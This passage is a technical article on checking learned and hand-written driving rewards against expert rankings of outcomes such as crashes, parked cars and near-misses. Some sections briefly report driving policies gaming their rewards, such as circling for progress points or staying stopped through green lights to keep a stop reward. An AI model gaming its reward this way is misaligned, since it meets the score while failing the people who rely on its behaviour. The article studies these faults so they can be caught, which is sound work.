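# Validating learned reward functions for autonomous driving against expert rankings

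## Driving rewards, returns and preference orderings

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores each step the machine takes, and training adjusts the machine's behaviour to make the total score as high as possible. Developers of self-driving cars often use it to refine a system that has already learned to imitate human drivers. Some developers write the reward function by hand, while others fit a learned reward to data, such as recordings of good drivers or people's judgements about which of two drives was better. Validating a learned reward against expert rankings means asking people who know driving to rank a set of drives from best to worst, then measuring how closely the reward's ranking matches theirs.

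A hand-written reward shows why anyone would bother. It comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out what it gives to three simple drives. At each step the reward is

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

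where $\Delta$ marks the change since the last step in distance covered along the route ($d$, in metres), speed ($v$, in km/h), overlap with the sidewalk ($s$), overlap with the opposite lane ($o$) and collision damage ($c$, from 0 to 1). A car that completes a one-kilometre route at 60 km/h collects 1,000 for distance and 3 for speed, 1,003 in all. A car that drives just as well for 500 metres, then swerves out of its lane and wrecks itself, collects 501. A car that never leaves its parking space collects 0. Total destruction of the vehicle costs 0.00002, which the car earns back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

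CARLA's reward therefore ranks the crash far above the parked car, and few people would agree. Seven of the nine published rewards that Knox and colleagues could test this way had the same fault. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a later, larger survey confirmed their findings, showing that most driving rewards combine many separate terms into one number and lose the terms' order of importance.

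### From steps to an order

Some definitions make the case exact. A trajectory is the record of one drive, or of part of one, as a sequence of states (where the car and everything around it are, and how they are moving) and actions (steering, braking, accelerating). What the trajectory amounts to for the people judging it is its outcome: a safe arrival, say, or a near-miss. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the car chooses its actions; strictly, it assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each state. The reward function $R$ gives a number to each step, and the return $G$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is the total:

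$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, counted from zero. The goal of training is to find the policy whose trajectories have the highest average return.

The factor $\gamma$ is the discount. At $\gamma = 1$ every step counts in full, as the figures above assume. Below 1, later steps count for less, which can reverse an ordering. Suppose a cruder reward than CARLA's gives one point per metre and a penalty of 1,000 for a crash. A car that drives at 60 km/h and crashes after 500 metres ends on −500, well below the parked car's 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, both common values in simulator work, the crash comes 300 steps in, when a point counts for about a twentieth of its undiscounted value. The penalty then counts for just under 50 and the metres for about 158, so the return is about +109. The car that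 crashes again ranks above the parked car, even though the reward function is unchanged.

Anyone checking a reward function must therefore also specify the discount factor. Knox and colleagues do not discount, following the usual convention for tasks with a definite end, but they note that nearly all the papers they reviewed discount to make training easier. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) evaluate the reward function and discount factor together as a single object.

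A trajectory with a higher return ranks higher, and trajectories with equal returns tie. Because returns are numbers, any set of trajectories has a complete ranking with no cycles. Experts' preference orderings may also contain ties, but they may be partial, with some pairs left undecided. A ranking also omits the sizes of the gaps between returns. Returns of 1,003, 501 and 0 give the same order as returns of 3, 2 and 1, but training maximises an average, so the sizes of the gaps matter too.

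### Learning a reward from data

Inverse reinforcement learning, the oldest of the common methods, starts from demonstrations. It assumes that a good driver acts as if maximising some unstated reward, and it searches for a reward function under which that driver's behaviour is optimal. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used it to learn driving styles in a highway simulation in 2004, according to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so demonstrations alone cannot identify the reward. At the extreme, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

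A current example is the planner that Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, built at the company Motional and drove for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas. At each moment a search procedure proposes candidate trajectories and a neural network gives each one a score $z_i$. The team trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving by raising the probability

$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp(z^*)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

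where $\tau^*$ is the candidate closest to what the human driver did, leaving out any that would have hit another road user. This teaches the network to pick the most human-like option. It teaches much less about the order of the rest, since a candidate that ends in a collision and one that merely brakes too hard enter the formula in the same way, as something the human did not do. A check against experts has to cover bad outcomes for exactly this reason: good drivers leave few of them in the data.

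Comparisons supply that missing information, provided somebody shows people bad drives as well as good ones. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. An annotator watches trajectories $A$ and $B$ and picks the better, and the model treats the pick as a noisy reading of the two returns:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A)-G(B))}}$$

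The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to". With equal returns the probability is 50%; a lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 3 makes it 95%. Fitting the reward means adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For each pair, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose an annotator prefers the parked car to the crash. A reward that gave both drives the same return would incur a loss of 0.69 on that pair. CARLA's reward gives the crash a return 501 higher, so it would incur a loss of about 501, and fitting would strongly favour parameters that reverse the order.

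Only differences between returns enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every return doesn't change its result. The model also assumes that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. What the fitted reward measures depends on what the annotators were asked to judge. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies this model to driving, with annotators picking the more ethically appropriate of two trajectories. If annotators picked the more comfortable ride instead, the same footage would produce a different reward.

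A third family of methods uses ratings or labels on single trajectories. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits rewards to coarse grades such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", using only the order of the grades. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents finer ratings for an open dataset of rare and difficult road situations from the robotaxi company Waymo. Expert labellers rated three possible five-second continuations of each scene from 0 to 10. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned "Critic" that analyses driving behaviour and generates signals for training other models.

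The labels don't have to come from people. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a model that predicts a rule-based driving score from the scene, and the prediction is then used as the reward for training a policy. Such a model can at best be as good as the rules behind its labels, so predicting the score accurately is not evidence that experts would agree with its scores.

Some newer methods skip the reward function. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), explains that preference-based methods usually adjust the policy directly from pairs of better and worse trajectories. That leaves no explicit reward model to compare with an expert's ranking.

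### Hand-written scores as rewards

Nothing in the check depends on where the numbers came from. Any function that gives a number to a trajectory also puts trajectories in order, and experts can be asked about that order whether an engineer wrote the function or a network learned it. The leading hand-written example is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score, or EPDMS. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use it to grade four-second driving plans in the NAVSIM benchmark, and Yang and colleagues report that other teams now use it directly as a training reward. In the simplified form that Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, give,

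$$\text{EPDMS} = \left(\prod_{m \in \text{penalties}} s_m\right) \cdot \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m s_m}{\sum_{m \in \text{quality}} w_m}$$

where each subscore $s_m$ lies between 0 and 1 and $w_m$ is its weight.

| Subscore | Part of the formula | Weight | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | penalty | – | 0, ½, 1 |
| Stays on drivable area | penalty | – | 0, 1 |
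| Correct driving direction | penalty | – | 0, ½, 1 |
| Obeys traffic lights | penalty | – | 0, 1 |
| Progress along the route | quality | 5 | 0 to 1 |
| Time to collision | quality | 5 | 0, 1 |
| Lane keeping | quality | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Comfort, given the preceding motion | quality | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Extended comfort | quality | 2 | 0, 1 |

Cao and colleagues add a filter so that the score ignores a violation if the human driver in the recorded scene broke the same rule.

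Because EPDMS multiplies the rest of the score by the collision subscore, it ranks a crash below a stationary car, whereas CARLA's reward ranked the crash higher. A car that stands still on an open road and breaks no rule gets nothing for progress but full marks on everything else, for a score of 11/16, or 0.69. A car that causes a collision scores 0, or at most 0.5 if the collision subscore is one half.

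EPDMS also has problems in the middle of its range. Consider two plans that are faultless except that the first makes only 80% of the possible progress and the second stays more than half a metre from the lane's centre for over two seconds. Without the filter, the formula gives the first plan 0.94 and the second 0.875. If the second car was passing a stopped vehicle, an experienced driver may well prefer its plan, and Song and colleagues found that EPDMS often misjudges such pairs.

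### Experts in place of an answer key

Unlike a game, driving has no official score to compare with a learned reward. Knox and colleagues point out that there is no apparent way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one, and Muslimani and colleagues note that most published measures of reward quality require the true reward. Specifying it would mean listing everything that matters about a drive (including arrival, travel time, injuries, legality, the passenger's comfort and the effect on nearby cyclists), for everyone it matters to, with the right weights. Testing the learned reward on held-out comparisons helps a little, but only shows that it predicts more judgements of the kind it was trained on.

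The remaining option is to ask people, and the easiest question is which of two drives is better. Scoring whole drives is harder because the scores also imply preferences between gambles. If a crash gets 0, staying parked 50 and arriving 100, a coin toss between crashing and arriving is as good as staying parked, which few people who chose those scores would accept. Judging only that staying parked is better than crashing doesn't imply this. Song and colleagues chose pairs for a more practical reason, that no accepted rubric exists for grading fine trade-offs. They criticize Waymo's 0-to-10 ratings on the same grounds, since the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear.

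Kharyal and colleagues argue that ratings carry more information than pairwise choices and may be less tiring to give. That is plausible for three broad grades, but much less so for an eleven-point scale. Pairs can also be hard to judge, and Song and colleagues discarded those they found too ambiguous. The dispute over which to collect matters less for a check, because ratings can be converted into pairs. Three drives rated 9, 6 and 2 yield three comparisons, and the check can use those and ignore the numbers.

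Whenever the expert prefers $A$ to $B$, the return of $A$ should be higher than that of $B$. Knox and colleagues apply this test to one pair at a time to look for flaws, while the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues summarizes the results for many pairs in a single number.

### Ranking, driving and approval

Passing that test answers whether the reward ranks outcomes as experts do. People easily confuse that question with two others, whether the car trained on the reward drives well and whether that car is safe enough to approve.

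Checking whether a reward function ranks trajectories as experts do requires trajectories, experts and the reward function, but no training run. *DriveJudge* (2026) addresses this question for a learned driving evaluator by counting how often the evaluator picks the trajectory that people preferred. *DriveReward* mainly tests driving performance by training policies on its reward model and measuring how well they drive, including in a CARLA-based benchmark. Both experiments are reasonable, but neither can replace the other.

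A reward function that ranks outcomes badly does not always produce bad driving. CARLA's reward gives a safe arrival twice the return of a crash, so on an easy road, where arrival is nearly certain, training on it could produce a car that arrives safely. But the reward also gives a crash a higher return than staying parked, so it favours setting off however unlikely a safe arrival is, even in fog or on ice.

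A reward function that agrees with expert rankings can also lead to bad driving. Training may fail to find the policy that maximises the reward, or it may find trajectories that no expert ever saw, such as the well-known loophole of driving in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. Yang and colleagues warn of a less obvious version with composite scores, where the total rises because the policy exploits one easy component while the driving overall gets no better.

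Developers often judge a reward function by watching the trained car drive. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until they were satisfied with the car's behavior. This can produce decent driving, but it fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training, and it doesn't test whether the reward ranks outcomes correctly.

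Approval depends on how often things go wrong, which no ranking contains. A reward could rank every crash below every safe arrival, as every expert does, and the car trained on it could still crash once a week.

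## Choosing the driving outcomes to compare

The smallest useful check needs only two drives from the CARLA example, the one that crashes halfway and the one where the car stays parked. Knox and colleagues presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a drive certain to end in a collision, and they calculated whether published reward functions ranked the two the same way.

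They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive, so the team wrote to the other papers' authors. They excluded one reward because a collision appears to be impossible in its task. The table gives the returns for the other nine. Only the first two rewards rank the crash below the parked car.

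| Driving task and year | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA's original reward, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
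| Town driving from camera images, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

The scales differ from row to row, so only the order within each row matters. For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues report −515.71, which corresponds to an impact at zero speed. The reward formula gives about −2,342 at the speed they assumed, but the order is the same with either value. They also caution against judging the racing game by road-safety standards.

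All seven rewards that failed include speed or distance terms at every step, and added up over half a route, those terms outweigh the collision penalty. The two that passed have no terms for speed or distance, and subtract a small amount for each step and a large amount for a collision.

Even when a reward function passes, the result can depend on how long the drives last. The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, so a parked car loses 0.05 a second. At the task's 20-second limit, its total is −1, well above the total for the crash. If the limit were longer than 202 seconds, the parked car would rank below the crash. Anyone building a test set therefore has to state how long each drive lasts, including the drives in which nothing happens.

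### Rewards since 2020

Later reviews suggest that the components of driving rewards have changed little. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen works that use one fixed penalty for any collision, and so penalize a slow scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. They found no framework for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

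*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that use CARLA. Collisions, speed and distance from the lane's centre were among the most common reward terms. Penalties for coming close to a collision were rare enough that the review lists them among its miscellaneous terms. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes the weighted sum as the typical form of reward, alongside newer rewards learned from preferences or generated with language models.

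These reviews sort reward terms into categories but don't calculate returns, so the share of newer rewards that would fail the crash test is unknown. At least one prominent design would fail it, the reward in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025). *CaRL* gives the car one point for each percent of the route it completes, and any collision ends the drive and subtracts one point. A car that crashes halfway therefore gets a return of 49, while a parked car gets 0.

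That is deliberate, because early in training a larger penalty could make the car less likely to set off. The resulting planner beat other reinforcement-learning planners on the team's CARLA benchmark. The ranking also depends on where the tester puts the crash, since a crash in the first 1% of the route would rank below the parked car.

Some recent reward functions have weights that vary, so the tester has to fix the weights before checking how the reward ranks a crash. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a simulator that varies the collision weight randomly between 0 and 1 to produce a varied population of drivers. The collision penalty is the weight times $1 + 0.1v$, where $v$ is the speed in metres per second, and driving straight along the road earns 0.00025 per step. For an impact at 10 m/s, the penalty cancels the reward from 4,000 steps of driving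 when the weight is 0.5, but only 80 steps when it is 0.01.

A reward can also have the opposite fault. *DriveMind* (2025) discusses a reward that only penalizes collisions. This reward correctly ranks the crash below the parked car, but it gives both the parked car and a safe arrival a return of 0, and the best strategy is often to stay put. The two-drive test can't catch this because neither drive reaches its destination.

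### Seven outcomes

Seven outcomes cover most of the relevant cases and are few enough for an expert to rank by hand. The table describes each outcome on a one-kilometre road with a 60 km/h limit and gives its undiscounted return under CARLA's reward. The returns follow Knox and colleagues' assumption that the car is still moving when a drive ends in an arrival or a crash.

| Outcome | Example | CARLA return |
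|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | Arrives in about a minute | 1,003 |
| Late arrival | Waits four minutes behind a van it could have passed, then drives on | 1,003 |
| Near-miss | Arrives on time after cutting across a cyclist's path half a second ahead | 1,003 |
| Injury crash | Hits a pedestrian halfway, at 40 km/h | 502 |
| Minor crash | Bumps an empty car halfway, at 5 km/h | 500.25 |
| Stopped in a live lane | Stops halfway with nothing ahead and stays there | 500 |
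| Parked throughout | Never sets off | 0 |

CARLA's reward has no term for time or for closeness to other people, so the first three drives tie. Of the three drives that end halfway, the one that hits a pedestrian ranks highest because the car was going fastest at the end and the reward for speed exceeds the penalty for damage.

Splitting crashes by severity reveals faults that a single "crash" entry would hide. The reward in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which is at least the right order. But it also subtracts 15 for leaving the road, so under these terms alone, leaving the road is penalized as much as hitting a pedestrian and more than hitting another vehicle.

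A particular service may need more outcomes in the comparison. For example, Knox and colleagues consider a car that always drops its passenger off halfway. If the reward is the share of the route completed, that car earns the same average reward as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest, but the team would certainly prefer the service that cancels.

### Two ways of standing still

A parked car is safe, but a car stopped in a live traffic lane is not. On a freeway, for example, another vehicle may hit it from behind. Knox and colleagues faced this problem with the highway reward function in their sample, whose task has a minimum speed of 40 km/h. They therefore defined "idle" as never sending the car out, which gives a return of 0. If they had used a car stopped on the highway, the test would have compared two dangerous outcomes.

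Rewards often don't distinguish between a car that is blocking traffic and one that has stopped to let someone cross. *SceneFactory* (2026) lists an idle penalty of 0.05 whenever speed falls below 1 m/s, to discourage the car from learning to stop and wait, and a penalty of 6 for colliding with the road's edge. As stated, the idle penalty applies in both cases. If it is applied once per step, 120 steps of standing still add up to the same penalty as that collision, ignoring other terms.

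*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a moderate reward for correct stops, such as those at red lights, and an equal penalty for unnecessary ones. However, a policy can exploit a reward for correct stops. Jaeger and colleagues trained a policy on an older CARLA reward that gives the full speed reward to a car stopped at a red light, and the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red. A stopped-car entry should therefore include a car that remains stopped at a green light, as well as one that stops on an open road.

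### Measuring near-misses

"Near-miss" needs a measurement behind it, or each expert will supply a different one. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car catching up with another in the same lane,

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. Traffic-safety researchers often treat an encounter as serious if the lowest TTC is below about 1.5 seconds, though thresholds of up to about 4 seconds are also in use.

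Post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, suits encounters where paths cross. If a cyclist clears the crossing point and a car gets there 0.8 seconds later, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Researchers commonly count a conflict as serious when the PET is below a limit of 1 to 1.5 seconds, but they may use a limit of up to 5 seconds to screen a large set of encounters.

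Reward designers haven't settled on a threshold either. The reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) subtracts 0.1 when TTC falls below a threshold sampled during training from between 0 and 10 seconds.

Both measures are incomplete. If one car follows another five metres behind, both at 100 km/h, the TTC is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but light braking by the front car could cause a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues still consider TTC a better sign of danger than distance or the time gap between vehicles, because a low TTC requires an immediate response and a short gap may not.

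The same TTC can also occur in very different situations. To stop short of a stationary obstacle, a car at speed $v$ must brake at $v/(2\,\text{TTC})$. At a TTC of 1.5 seconds, a car doing 5 m/s needs a gentle 1.7 m/s², while a car doing 25 m/s needs 8.3 m/s², close to the limit of tyres on a dry road.

Post-encroachment time (PET) can be measured only when two paths cross, and it can be long even after an emergency stop. If a car brakes hard for a child, waits, and drives on five seconds after the child has passed, the PET is five seconds, although the time to collision (TTC) just before braking may have been under one second.

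It makes sense to record both measures and speed, and to use them to find candidate near-misses for the experts to judge. The selection shouldn't rely only on a threshold that the reward also contains. If the reward penalises a TTC below 1.5 seconds and the tester picks near-misses by the same rule, the set will leave out every near-miss that the reward fails to penalise.

### Where the drives come from

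Recorded drives contain real roads and real people but very few crashes, and they are hard to edit realistically. In *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, Fischer, Werling and colleagues build driving tests in which other vehicles follow fixed paths whatever the car does, and they acknowledge that this assumption isn't true in general. If the tester makes the car brake earlier than it did in the recording, the driver behind won't react and may run into it, a collision caused more by the test method than by the car's driving.

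A simulator can produce any crash on demand and repeat the scene exactly. However, it leaves out much of how people respond to a strange manoeuvre, and the tester has to infer injuries from the impact speed and who was hit. Some rewards only work in simulation. For example, Abouelazm and colleagues point out that collision damage, which CARLA's reward uses, is extremely hard to calculate on real roads.

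Partly trained policies make the mistakes that arise during training. In one of Jaeger and colleagues' experiments, a policy had learned to accelerate but not yet to steer. The reward has to rank such drives correctly if training is to improve on them. Most are easy to judge, however, and they don't show the subtler ways a policy can exploit the reward after longer training. Saving the policy at several stages of training widens the range of skill, but all the drives still come from one learning algorithm.

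Software can also search for difficult cases. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a program that checks a formal model of the vehicle and its reward against rules, such as a rule that other rewards must not make up for a lost safety reward. The check runs before training, and when a rule fails, the program returns a sequence of events that breaks it. The search can find only failures that the simplified model can represent.

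Whatever the mix of recorded and simulated drives, arrivals and crashes should come from the same sources. If every arrival is recorded and every crash is simulated, a reward learned from camera images could rank them correctly just by distinguishing real footage from rendered footage.

### Changing one thing at a time

Two unrelated drives differ in dozens of ways, so if the reward function ranks them wrongly, the error doesn't show which difference caused it. To test for a suspected loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a drive that contains the bad behaviour, altering it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original drive scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

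In a simulator, the tester can fix the route, the weather and the other road users, replay a drive up to a chosen moment, and change one thing from there. Both versions then start from the same state, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) requires for its agreement measure.

The near-miss in the table above is an edited version of the safe arrival, so their tie shows that CARLA's reward doesn't respond to the cyclist. Another good pair, for the green-light fault, would be two drives that are identical until the light changes, after which one car goes and the other waits. Jaeger and colleagues discovered the fault by training a policy and watching it, but this pair could have exposed it before any training.

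Comparing two drives that differ by a single change can expose a flaw in a reward function. The 2018 town-driving reward subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 100 for every tenth of a second that the car overlaps the opposite lane. If a car hits a pedestrian at 60 km/h in one drive, and in the other swerves into the empty opposite lane for one second instead, the reward subtracts 100 for the collision and 1,000 for the swerve, so it ranks the collision higher. The length of the clip also matters, because the lane penalty grows with the amount of the swerve that the clip includes.

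If both clips cover equal time and stop at the crash, the reward ranks hitting the pedestrian higher by 900. But the crash ends the drive, while the swerving car goes on earning 60 per step, or 600 a second, so the order becomes correct after another second and a half. An expert would rank the two outcomes the same way wherever the clips ended. A tester who used only whole drives would never see the fault, although it affects any drive in which the pedestrian appears close to the destination.

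Editing a driving outcome rarely changes only one thing. A swerve also affects comfort and arrival time, and a longer wait adds time steps. If the reward is hand-written, the tester can print each term for both versions to see whether the intended change caused the difference in total reward. A neural network may have no separate terms to print, so the tester needs several edits of different sizes, such as passing the cyclist at half a second, one second and two seconds.

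### Agreed pairs and disputed pairs

The seven outcomes make 21 pairs. Any reasonable panel would probably agree on 16 of them:

- A safe arrival beats the other six outcomes.
- An injury crash loses to the other five.
- A minor crash loses to a late arrival and to staying parked.
- A late arrival beats staying parked and stopping in a live lane.
- Staying parked beats stopping in a live lane.

CARLA's reward gets nine of these right, ties two and reverses five.

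The ranking of the remaining five pairs depends on details. Four of them compare the near-miss with a late arrival, a parked car, a stopped car and a minor crash. Someone who judges by results will rank the near-miss above the minor crash because there was no contact, but someone who judges by risk may reverse them because the cyclist was half a second from a serious injury and the bumped car was empty. In the fifth pair, a car stopped in a live lane may be worse than a minor crash on a fast road at night but better on a quiet street at noon.

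Context can also move a pair from one group to the other. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a passenger can order an emergency stop, and a car that stops midway in response has behaved correctly. Knox and colleagues note that a passenger dropped off short of a drug store will mind far more if they needed urgent medicine than if they wanted a snack.

Fischer and colleagues observe that human drivers often keep less than the following distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a widely cited formal model of safe driving. A panel of experienced drivers may well disagree about how to rank two outcomes that differ only in following distance, even though it seems to be purely a matter of safety.

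If the reward reverses the panel's ranking of an agreed pair, the reward is at fault, and the tester can look for the cause straight away. For a disputed pair, the description has to include the road, the traffic and the purpose of the trip, and a disagreement may reflect the panel as much as the reward. Pooling the two groups into one score hides this difference. A reward that matches the panel on 18 of 21 pairs may have missed three disputed pairs, or it may rank hitting a pedestrian above staying parked, stopping in the lane and bumping an empty car.

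### Keeping test drives out of training

Once a team has a good set of test drives, it will be tempted to train on them, and the method of Fischer and colleagues does so openly. Developers of automated cars often keep libraries of scenario tests. Each places the car in a fixed situation and checks one property of the drive that results, for instance that the final speed is within 1 m/s of the target. The team writes the property as a number $f(\tau)$ that is zero or more when the drive $\tau$ passes, and models the chance of a pass as

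$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(\tau)}}$$

A search program then tries new settings for the planner, mostly weights in its cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). It runs the scenarios, usually keeps settings that make the tests more likely to pass, and emphasizes tests that still fail. It stops when every test passes.

Training therefore stops when the learned settings pass all of those tests, so only other tests can show whether the cost function is any good. In simulation, Fischer and colleagues used 40 tests for training and held back 40 for validation. The learned settings passed all 80, up from about half. This was a favourable case because the team had derived the tests from drives by a planner with the same cost terms, so they knew that some settings would pass them all. With recorded traffic, settings trained on six tests from three scenes passed all six, then passed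 24 of 30 tests from 15 other scenes. The 80% pass rate on the other scenes is the informative result, although human drivers differ so much that probably no settings would pass every test.

They also propose automating the method, so that whenever a software change makes a test fail, the program retunes the planner until every test passes again. This is a reasonable way to use old tests for tuning, but a team that adopts it needs a separate set of tests for validation.

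The leak between training and test data is easier to overlook when the reward is learned from comparisons. Twenty drives of one route make 190 pairs. If the team randomly sets aside a fifth of the pairs for testing, each drive has only about a 1% chance that all 19 of its pairs end up in the training set. Nearly every drive therefore appears in both sets, and the reward can score well on the test by memorizing which drives usually won. The team has to split the data by scene instead, keeping all edited versions of a drive in the same set.

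The specific drives used for validation must be hidden from the people adjusting the reward as well as from the training program. If a developer looks at a failed pair, changes a weight and runs the same pair again, that pair has become training data. The general principle that a crash is worse than staying parked can't be kept secret and doesn't need to be, since the reward should learn it.

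## Collecting rankings from driving experts

Once the test drives are chosen, experts can judge them by picking the better of two drives, ranking several, rating each on a scale, or labeling each one reasonable or not.

| Form of judgment | Answers for 20 drives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two | 190, one for every pair | Size of the gap, and whether either drive is acceptable |
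| Ranking several | One list of 20, or several shorter lists | Contradictions, because a list can't contain any |
| Rating on a scale | 20 | Order among drives with equal ratings |
| Reasonable or not | 20 | All order within each label |

Comparing every pair of clips is slow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people took three to five seconds per comparison, but the clips, which showed simulated robots and video games, lasted only one or two seconds. Twenty driving clips make 190 pairs. If each clip lasts 20 seconds and the expert watches one at a time, just watching all the pairs would take over two hours, while watching each clip once to rate it would take less than seven minutes.

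Asking people to compare two items directly gives more reliable comparisons than asking them to score each item. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Some people estimated numbers, such as the ages of people in photographs, while others picked the larger of two. The team then turned the estimates into comparisons. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, by 13% to 17% for ages and 17% to 46% for distances between cities. Two tasks had no correct answer, so "error" there means disagreement with other participants. The people who compared also finished sooner, but they may have had fewer questions, since each comparison covers two items.

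In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts on Chinese painting judge 150 paintings, both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5, with five experts for each type of painting. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, so in driving it may matter more for courtesy than for crashes.

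An expert doesn't have to judge every pair. Zhao and colleagues used only half of the possible pairs, and a test on subsamples suggested that using all of them would barely change the ranking. According to *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), the value of a comparison depends heavily on which items are paired.

Ranking several drives at once takes less work than comparing every pair. Seven drives make 21 pairs, but an efficient sorting method needs at most 13 comparisons, and the order of the remaining pairs follows from the finished list. However, the list hides any contradictions in the expert's preferences. An expert who would have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons has to drop one of those preferences to write the list. Keeping seven videos in mind is also much harder than keeping two in mind.

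Ratings are quick, but one rater's 6 may be another's 8. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses this problem mathematically. Even if all raters agree on the order, a researcher has to use some questions to find out where each rater sets the boundaries between grades. The paper concludes that comparisons are much more efficient for fine-grained rankings. However, ratings can show that two crashes are both unacceptable, whereas a comparison only shows which one the rater prefers. It therefore makes sense to collect comparisons and add ratings for a few of the drives.

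The simplest question to ask annotators is one with a yes-or-no answer. For *DriveJudge*, a team at NVIDIA selected human driving that scored badly on rule-based measures and asked annotators whether it followed reasonable practice in that scene. The annotators labelled 10,732 segments, which the team cut into 33,577 two-second windows, and 15.3% of the windows counted as failures. Two windows picked at random therefore have different labels 26% of the time (2 × 0.153 × 0.847), and the labels give no order for the other 74% of pairs. For example, running a red light and cutting a corner on a left turn are both labelled unreasonable, so the labels don't show which is worse.

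### Waymo's labelling, step by step

Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset uses ratings, and Xu and colleagues describe in detail how labellers produced them.

The labeller first selects the critical moment. They watch the whole 20-second video, work out what the critical event is and what the car should do, and then look for the earliest frame in which the event is visible. Under the instructions, the vehicle must already have begun to respond in this frame, typically by starting to brake or change lanes. The labeller also writes down why they chose the frame. All the candidate trajectories start from it, so none of them can show a car that responded sooner.

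Next, a motion-prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then samples a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The labeller chooses three from this set, at least one of which must be appropriate driving. The other two should show different behaviour that may be worse.

Three trajectories give only three pairs to compare, whereas 64 would give 2,016. The labeller chooses the three partly because they differ in quality, so they are probably easier to rank than three random candidates. A reward function could rank them correctly and still misrank trajectories that are closer in quality.

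Finally, the labeller scores each of the three from 0 to 10. Every trajectory starts with 10 points and loses some for each fault.

| Dimension | Examples of faults | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collision, near-miss | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
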